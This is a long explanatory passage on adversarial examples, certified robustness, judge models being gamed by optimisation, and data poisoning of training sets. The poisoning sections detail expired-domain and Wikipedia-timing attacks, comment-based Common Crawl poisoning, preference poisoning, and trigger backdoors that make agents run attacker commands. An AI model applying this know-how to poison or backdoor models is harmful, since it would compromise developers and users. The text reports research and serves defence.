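R_rob(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in S(x).

S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the threat model permits. For each ordinary input x drawn from D, the attacker picks the version x′ in S(x) that gives the highest loss, and robust risk is the average of that loss over ordinary inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust risk is the share of ordinary inputs that have at least one permitted version the model gets wrong. Worst-case performance is performance on the input an attacker would choose.

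The two risks can differ greatly. The inputs that a model gets wrong may be so rare under D that no test includes one, even though nearly every ordinary input is close to one. A model can therefore have a risk of 1% and a robust risk near 100%.

In research on images, S(x) is usually a ball containing every x′ within some distance ε of x. Researchers mainly measure this distance with the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value in the image may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it lets an attacker change one pixel a lot or many pixels a little.

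Robust risk is still partly an average, because the starting input is drawn from D. This fits a vandal who puts stickers on whatever road sign stands at a junction, but a malware author can start from any program and will naturally choose one with a misclassified version nearby. A robust risk of 5% therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can search for the inputs that make up that 5%.

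### How small changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel, so the model receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, with d = 150,528.

It answers "cat" if the score is positive. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. All 150,528 changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

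ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the attacker can change each value by one step, ε = 1/255, which nobody would notice. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing one value moves the score by only about 0.00004, but changing all 150,528 values so that each change lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A cat photograph that scored 3 would then score −2.9.

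Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of each one-step change, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.015. The attacker's changes move the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far. A tester who tried a million randomly altered copies of the photograph would find no errors and might reasonably report that the model tolerates one-step changes well.

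In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in neural networks that classify images. An input altered, often slightly, to make a trained model get it wrong is now called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the problem largely to the arithmetic above. A deep network often behaves almost linearly near any given image, though it is not linear as a whole. Near that image, the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each input value) takes the place of the weights. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient quickly and move every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

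*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, offers evidence that greater capability alone does not prevent such mistakes. The evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs are designed to withstand an opponent. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo. The adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack harder but did not stop it, even at 10 million search steps, far more than the program needs to beat people.

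### Randomised smoothing

An obvious fix is adversarial training, in which a program looks for adversarial examples near each training image and trains the model to classify them correctly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) called it the most successful of the defenses that lack a proof of robustness. However, a failed attack on such a model shows only that this particular attack found nothing, and researchers later broke many defenses that had seemed to work.

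A certificate avoids this problem because it is a computed proof that no attack of a stated size can change a given prediction. Some programs can determine exactly whether a small network has an adversarial example near a given image, but by 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 artificial neurons. Faster methods gave up exactness but still could not handle networks good enough for ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers, usually with 1,000 possible labels.

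Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the network at all. It starts with any classifier f and adds noise to the input many times:

1. Make many copies of the image x.
2. In each copy, add independent random noise to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. Run f on every noisy copy and return the most common answer.

The procedure as a whole is a new classifier, g. Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer on every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

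R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. For scale, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each.

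The proof is easiest to follow with only two possible answers, "cat" and "dog". The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and f answers "cat" on 99% of the cloud. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The defender knows nothing about f except the 99%, so the proof has to consider the f for which this move would do the most damage. It turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with all the "dog" answers on the far side. For that classifier, the share of "cat" answers after the move is

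Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and Φ(*z*) is the area to the left of *z*. If the attacker moves the image by 1.0, which is two standard deviations when σ = 0.5, the share falls from 99% to Φ(0.33), about 63%, and "cat" still wins. At 1.2 it falls to 47% and "cat" loses. The two answers tie exactly at σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 1.16. Any other f with the same 99% does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

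The argument doesn't require f to be robust, or even to be a neural network. The attacker may know all its parameters, and f may fail on adversarial examples right next to x, as long as they occupy too little of the cloud to change the vote. The noise is also much larger than the attack. With σ = 0.5, the noise in a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical length of 0.5 × 388, or 194, while the attack has a length of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities would fail.

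Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, but their formula gave smaller radii. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer and 100,000 more to compute a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. They then set p_B to one minus that value. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. As with a cryptographic key, this probability comes from the defender's random draws, which the attacker does not control. But an attacker who can try repeatedly gets a new chance with each attempt, so the defender should choose the confidence level with the number of attempts in mind.

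Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can't be certain that the next one would, so the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8σ. More copies raise this limit very slowly. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen's team 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time.

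An attacker can make the system keep abstaining by changing an input to bring the vote close to a tie without changing the winner. In the terms used for spam filters, the basic certificate therefore protects integrity but not availability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this attack and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

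Researchers compare these methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the system gives the right answer and a certificate of at least a given radius. On 500 ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. They had to train the network f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clear ones does badly with this much noise.

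Later researchers kept the ordinary classifier by first passing each noisy copy through a denoiser, usually a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which aims to avoid using a single noise level for all images, also relies on diffusion denoisers.

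Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser in this approach misjudges the noise, so the cleaned picture differs from the original in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. For each picture, they search for noise that makes the cleaned version as hard as possible to classify, then train the classifier on that version. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1 to 64%, from 59% with training on ordinary random noise.

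The 64% figure comes from only 100 ImageNet pictures, so it has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and some of the improvement could be due to chance. The ImageNet comparison also covers only earlier versions of the same method. The gain over the 2019 result is too large to be due to chance, but much of it comes from better components, including a denoiser with 552 million parameters.

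Another family of methods uses Lipschitz constants instead of sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than K times that distance. If a two-answer model gives an input a score of *s*, no change to the input shorter than |*s*|/K can flip the score's sign. In the linear example, K is the length of the list of weights, 0.01 × 388 = 3.88, so the cat photograph with a score of 3 is safe against any change shorter than 0.77. For a deep network, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful.

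Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep K small by building the network from operations that never stretch distances. Most of its parameters are in orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, and the training method keeps the matrices orthogonal, or very nearly so, at every update. This let them train networks of one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, where the earlier Lipschitz models in their comparison had at most 86 million. The larger network reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, while the best of those earlier models reached 14.2%. A second version, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, reached 41.2%.

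| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Hu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | – | – | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | – |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 22.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | – |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | – |

Smoothing is well ahead in the table, but it takes a lot of computation. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the denoiser and classifier 10,000 times for each picture. To get a certificate of radius 3 with σ = 1, no more than about three of those runs can give a different answer. The Lipschitz network gives its certificate from a single run, with no risk of error from random sampling.

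Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Of the two LipNeXt models, the one trained for the larger radius gets 41.0% of unaltered pictures right, and the other gets 57.0%. The smoothed classifier of 2025 gets 79% right at its lower noise level and 68% at its higher one. The best unprotected ImageNet classifier in early 2023 got 91.0% right, according to FAR.AI's essay.

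A certified accuracy of 64% is also an average over pictures. On the other 36%, the system either gives a wrong answer or cannot rule out an attack at that radius, and an attacker who can choose the picture will choose one of those.

All these figures are for classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Multimodal models, which take both pictures and text and may reply in sentences, are harder to certify. Hu and colleagues have yet to even train their network on pictures paired with text, which they leave to future work. Attacks on multimodal models can be very crude. FAR.AI's essay shows one on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. The attacker writes no code and only puts misleading words in the picture.

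### The specification problem

A certificate of radius 1.16 covers infinitely many altered pictures, but it doesn't cover the attack on the linear model. That attack moves all 150,528 values by one brightness step, a change of length 388/255, or about 1.52. Cohen and colleagues point out in defense of their method that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so σ and the radius can grow with the resolution. Even so, brightening the whole picture by five steps, which most people would barely notice, makes a change of length 7.6, more than twice the largest radius in the table. Turning the picture slightly or moving it one pixel to the left can change it by much more.

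The ball can also be too large. Suppose a model reads amounts from photographed invoices, and someone darkens ten pixels by 80 steps to put a faint decimal point into "1500". The change has a length of about 1. A certificate of radius 1.16 would guarantee that the model still reads "1500", which is now the wrong amount.

The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the builder wants a policy like "the answer stays the same whenever the meaning does", and the certificate establishes only that the answer stays the same within a certain distance. Nobody can list every picture that should count as the same picture. This is the specification problem, and it resembles the gap that Goguen and Meseguer saw between a proof about a system and what its users need. A larger radius would cover more harmless changes, but also more changes that should alter the answer.

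In many applications, attackers have no reason to keep their inputs close to ordinary ones. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that a malicious program only has to get past the detector and doesn't have to look like any particular harmless program. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture or invent a distortion that no researcher has studied, and viewers may tolerate a lot of damage to a free film. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help a field make progress, but they advise researchers not to concentrate on any one simplification and suggest also studying attacks that people can see and attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance.

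Defending against several kinds of change at once is difficult too. FAR.AI's essay cites Tramèr and colleagues, who found trade-offs between robustness to different kinds of change, such as small changes in pixel values and shifts in position. A builder may therefore not be able to get a certificate for each kind and combine them in one model. Outside toy problems, FAR.AI found no effective defense against attackers who can alter an input in any way.

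Open-ended text is harder still, because every part of the formula for robust risk becomes unclear. There is no obvious choice of S(x). Limiting the attacker to replacing three words in an email doesn't reliably limit the change in meaning, because replacing one word can turn "do not pay" into "do now pay", while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. There is also no single right answer y. Two good summaries of the same email may share hardly any words, and a bad summary may differ from a good one by a single wrong figure. The loss ℓ needs a procedure for judging how bad a reply is.

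Some security policies do not depend on deciding which inputs are similar. The policy for the bank's repaired database query is that a visitor's text never alters the structure of the query, and it applies to every possible string. For a language model, a developer could adopt a policy about actions, such as "the assistant never sends mail to an address the user has not approved". An ordinary program can check that policy without understanding the mail. The policy does not make the assistant's summaries correct, so the developer still has to judge their quality.

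### Models that judge other models

People can't read every reply, so developers often use another model as the judge. A reward model, for instance, learns from human ratings to score answers, and developers then train the main language model to produce answers that score higher. Developers also use models to screen outputs, compare competing arguments and test other models for faults. The judge is itself a trained network that performs well on average, but how it performs on the worst inputs is unknown.

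FAR.AI's essay argues that many proposals for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, depend on models that can be exploited. The attacker is the training process. It searches for outputs that a judge model scores highly, so a bad answer that the judge overrates is as useful to the search as a good one. The essay rates the risk as high when the judge's scores directly train the main model. It rates the risk lower for training a model to imitate human examples and for tools that only inspect a finished model, because neither directly rewards the main model for fooling the judge. These ratings are subjective, and the essay notes that even inspection tools create some pressure to fool them, since developers who see a bad result will usually adjust the training and try again.

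*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes a broader version of the argument. It distinguishes making a system useful from making it secure against something that searches for its flaws. In its example, prison staff watch the prisoners at work in one office block. The prisoners do better work there but dig their tunnel from the next block, so the monitoring has made them more useful without necessarily making the prison more secure.

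In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that nobody is attacking the judge on purpose. If developers avoid building a hostile system, the reader argues, they need very low failure rates but not security against an adversary. The objection has some merit, because training involves no planning and a typical training run explores far fewer possibilities than an attacker with the judge's parameters and plenty of time could.

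A search doesn't need to be hostile to find rare errors, though. Suppose that, of the answers a language model ordinarily writes, one in 10,000 is bad but gets a higher score from the judge than any good answer. In an ordinary test the judge would look excellent. Now suppose a program generates N answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps a bad one is

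1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

This is 1% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 10,000. Choosing the maximum makes a rare error common, even though no one has designed an attack and every answer is drawn from the usual distribution. Training on the scores can go further, because it makes highly rated answers more likely and can lead to answers the original model would almost never have written. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion makes much the same point, that the danger comes from optimisation that finds loopholes and extreme cases, whether or not it is adversarial.

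How low a judge's failure rate must be therefore depends on how hard something searches for its mistakes. A judge that is wrong once in 10,000 cases may be fine for choosing between two drafts but useless for choosing among a million. Developers can limit the search, for example by penalising the main model for moving far from its original behaviour, but this also limits how much the model can improve.

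They can also keep correcting the judge. If people regularly rate the main model's latest answers, they will find some that the judge overrated, and the judge can learn from their corrections. It then only has to be accurate about the answers the model currently gives. A modest number of ratings will be enough if the judge learns a general lesson from each correction, but people may never catch up if every loophole needs its own correction. FAR.AI warns in its essay that the main model may learn to exploit the judge faster than people can respond, or may learn to give answers that fool people too.

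In a debate quoted in the LessWrong essay, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that designers would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms to a system's objective when they saw bad behaviour. Engineers improve most products by correcting mistakes as they appear, which works well when the mistakes are visible and the harm is reversible. The essay gives the counterexample of an insecure government computer system, where an intruder may already be at work inside it by the time anyone notices.

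FAR.AI's essay included personal estimates from March 2023 of a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that someone solves it after that point, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. "Solved" meant only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. The estimates predate the certified results of 2025 and 2026, but those results concern small changes to pictures and are only slightly relevant to models that judge text. The essay favored looking for alignment methods that still work when some of their component models are exploitable.

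## How malicious data enters a training set and how little is needed

A certificate for an image classifier takes the trained network as given, so it offers no protection against an attacker who supplied some of the training images. Such an attacker has to get enough malicious data into the training set to change the model. Most research on data poisoning has assumed that the attacker has access to the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) cite dozens of papers that make this assumption, and investigate whether an outsider could gain that access.

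### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original websites. Distributing the pictures themselves would take a lot of storage and could raise copyright and privacy problems. The list stays fixed once its maintainers publish it, but a website's owner can replace the picture at any address on the site. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the maintainer who checked an address and the developer who later downloads from it see different pictures.

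An attacker can take over a website's addresses without breaking into it. People lease domain names for limited periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put new content at all its old addresses. Under this threat model, the attacker can read a public list and spend some money, but can't change the captions or add addresses.

In 2022, Carlini's team looked up the domains in ten datasets. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.5% of those in a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of compilation, buying expired domains for $1,000 would have given control of 0.1% of its images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

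Some attacks need very little malicious data. Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time. In another test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To check whether they were, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any pictures. After filtering out search engines and other crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

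The researchers also checked whether someone had already carried out this attack by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. The only match belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. For LAION-400M they examined only a sample of the changed sites, so they could have missed a small attack. Six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of their images, which let a downloader detect a changed file.

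### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live pages and instead offers complete copies, which it made on the 1st and 20th of each month at the time of the study. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would rarely appear in a copy. But an edit that is present when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site five minutes later.

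The program that copies Wikipedia is easy to predict. It takes nearly a day to work through the English edition, in a fixed order and at almost the same speed each time. If it reached an article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably take about nine hours next time too. Wikipedia publishes the starting time, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when the program would copy an article.

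An attacker must edit a Wikipedia page before the snapshot copies it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to reverse the change. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. With the best timing, an estimated minimum of 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. The median for the other languages studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable, and developers of models for those languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

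The researchers estimated these figures from records and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to vandalise millions of articles. But an attacker who wanted only 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,800 well-timed edits (250 / 0.065). The attacker could spread them across many accounts, though moderators might still notice the pattern.

### Comments on other people's pages

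Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection of training text. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. An attacker can't buy or edit most of those pages but can leave comments on some of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a comment would end up in a training set.

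They divided the journey into stages and multiplied the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first number comes from a scan of 181,857 Common Crawl pages, 3.4% of which had comments. For the second, the researchers replaced the comments in their stored copies of these pages with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers use to strip out menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived.

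The third number is the combined result of several filters from the same project. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier trained to recognise good writing passed 47.1% of what was left. Together they passed 5.5% of the pages, compared with 7.2% when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, so the planted text made little difference. The filters assess each page as a whole, so the quality of an article helps the comments below it pass.

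At this rate, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.00134, or about 186,000, randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. But most of those pages have no comments, which the attacker can see immediately. If we count only pages with comments, the number is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. Graf and colleagues use the larger figure and suggest a range of 100,000 to a million pages.

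Either number could be too low. The sample contains only pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages it will visit next. Some sites require an account, block automated posting or have moderators who delete spam. For ethical reasons, the team tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. A company with stricter filters than Dolma 3's would also admit fewer comments. However, an attacker can run the public filters on a page first and comment only where the page is likely to pass.

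The same method showed that online advertisements are a poor way to get malicious text into a training set, even though they can appear on thousands of sites. A browser loads ads after the page itself, and Common Crawl stores the page without them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In one test, this rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

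### Annotators and users

An attacker can also supply malicious data as a paid annotator, either by getting hired or by taking over an annotator's account. The developer asked for this text, so it doesn't have to get through a crawler. It remains unclear how hard this is in practice, and researchers start from different assumptions. One team that works on pretraining attacks regards the data used after pretraining as usually private and safe. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that developers often get this data from third parties and can't always verify it. Neither team measured how often a dishonest annotator would be caught.

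A malicious annotator can control a large share of a training set. If 100 annotators do equal shares of the work, each supplies 1% of the data, which would be an enormous share of the web. Annotated sets are also small, so an attacker needs to alter few examples. Sanderson's team used 4,500 examples to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Altering 2% of these, or 90 examples, made a model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. This was measured before any further training, which changes the result considerably.

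Ordinary users have less control than annotators because they usually can't write the model's answers, but an attack may not require that. Developers often train on preferences, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the preference attack that Sanderson and colleagues simulated, the attacker adds a trigger phrase to the question and marks the worse answer as better. A user can do both when a chatbot offers two answers and asks which is better.

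That user would still have to wait for the chatbot to offer a harmful answer, and the attack needed at least about 1% of the pairs. With millions of honest users, this would take a great many accounts. The experiments also altered a stored dataset, so they don't show how well the attack would work against a company that monitors its ratings. The spam filter of 2008 is a better example of poisoning through live feedback.

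### The 250-document result

Until recently, researchers expressed the attacker's budget as a share of the training set, like the ε in Steinhardt's game. This made large models look safer. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, an attacker must supply a hundred times as much text when the training set is a hundred times larger, and few outsiders could supply that much.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random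 through the text and trained every combination three times.

The attack was meant to teach the model a simple behaviour, writing gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The team measured the effect with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely choices for each token, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

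The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it easily passed this threshold in models of every size, with increases above 200. The amount of clean text made almost no difference, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

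Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger quantity of clean data and help explain why it doesn't dilute the poison. The spam filter suggests another reason. If a word never occurs in legitimate mail, *b* is zero in the formula *a* / (*a* + *b*), so the word's raw spam score is 1 however much legitimate mail the filter has processed. Similarly, if a trigger never occurs in honest text, no honest document shows the model what should follow it. The comparison is only suggestive, because neural networks don't count words in this way.

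The pattern also held for a different behaviour. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But the model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed closely together, perhaps because it then had fewer separate updates in which to learn the behaviour.

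The number mattered more than the share in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They fitted the results with a formula for the attack success rate (here, the share of triggered requests that the model obeys), given *n* training examples of which β are poisoned:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−*q*), where *q* = 0.86^β.

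As β grows, *q* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. *n* has very little effect. If the developer goes from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same result. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than the shape of the curve.

### What later training removes

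Training on clean data later may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this in Pythia, where a backdoor that made the model switch languages faded slowly as the model trained on more clean text. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they could not explain why.

More targeted training worked much faster. The team trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, which teaches a model to respond well to harmful requests. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model the team had poisoned through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

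Later training helps only if the developer happens to train against the planted behaviour. Because developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, they train by default against a backdoor that makes a model answer them. They might not train against one that produces gibberish. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which the Souly team discusses, is consistent with this. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, and those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

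Safety training can also hide a backdoor without removing it. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning examples and then trained the models on clean preference data. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, and a developer who tested the models then would probably have judged them safe. But the backdoor came back when some of the preference data carried the same trigger.

The effect of poisoning depends on how the developer uses the preferences. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone had no effect after DPO on clean pairs. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone gave the attack a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the pairs gave 100%. The paper describes the last two as equal budgets, but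 they are percentages of different datasets, so the number of altered examples differs.

The older method uses the pairs to train a reward model instead. With this method, neither kind of poisoning had much effect alone, even with 5% of the pairs altered. Combining the two mostly worked on the larger models but not on the smallest.

The results of Sanderson and colleagues point to a narrower threat than the one they describe, in which several attackers each look harmless in isolation. When they gave the two attackers different triggers, the attacks had separate effects, and the one on the earlier stage had little or none. The strong combinations all used the same trigger at both stages, so in practice they need one attacker with access to both, or two who have agreed on a phrase. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages also suppressed the early backdoor enough that the reward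 model could not revive it. A developer who buys examples and preferences from the same supplier should still test the finished model, since checking each dataset's effect separately could miss the attack.

### Backdoors in agents

An agent with a backdoor could do more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to run a program of the attacker's choosing whenever a trigger appeared.

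One study pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model was then trained further on clean data, first on sample answers, then on safety preferences with DPO, and finally on command-line tasks that a program could score. In the study's threat model, the attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the later stages.

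The team tried two types of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of symbols that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker also has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers, where the victim would supply it without the attacker's help. The table gives the success rates after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

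| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, within 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, within 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because an agent may meet a trigger many times and the attacker has to succeed only once. At 1.8% per attempt, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time, but the measured figure is 10.5%, so the attempts are not independent. The successes must be concentrated in certain requests or models, and repeating a request that the backdoor doesn't affect gains the attacker nothing.

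The backdoor survived the clean training, and fine-tuning made it more effective. Before fine-tuning, the largest model responded to the ordinary trigger at least once in 32 attempts on 30% of requests. This rose to 92% afterwards because the model had learned how to issue commands, and later stages barely changed the rate. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because without a trigger the poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples and did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

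The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in prose, as technical documentation might. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded within 32 attempts on 3.2% of requests using the imitated conversations and 92.7% using the prose. The team suggests that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves intact what the model has learned as a fact. The prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

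The 0.1% share used in this attack came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document attack. At the rate Graf's team estimated, an attacker would have to leave about 12.6 million comments to get that many into a training set.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger. The largest model ran the command on 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts with 2,500 documents, and on 0.8% with 20 times as many. The difference is probably noise, because more poison should not make an attack weaker. The team also concludes this, because it had only one run at each level. The backdoor persisted at 2,500 documents, but this is weak evidence that such a small attack would be useful.

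### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In these experiments with agents, larger models were much easier to poison. Graf and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They planted opinions, such as a preference for one aircraft manufacturer over its rival, and measured how often a model rated a sentence favouring the attacker's company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, pretraining raised this rate by about 19 to 21 percentage points regardless of model size. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the increase and the largest only 2.6.

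| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Pretraining text | 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens at every size |
| Planted behaviour | An opinion, with no trigger | A command that follows a trigger |
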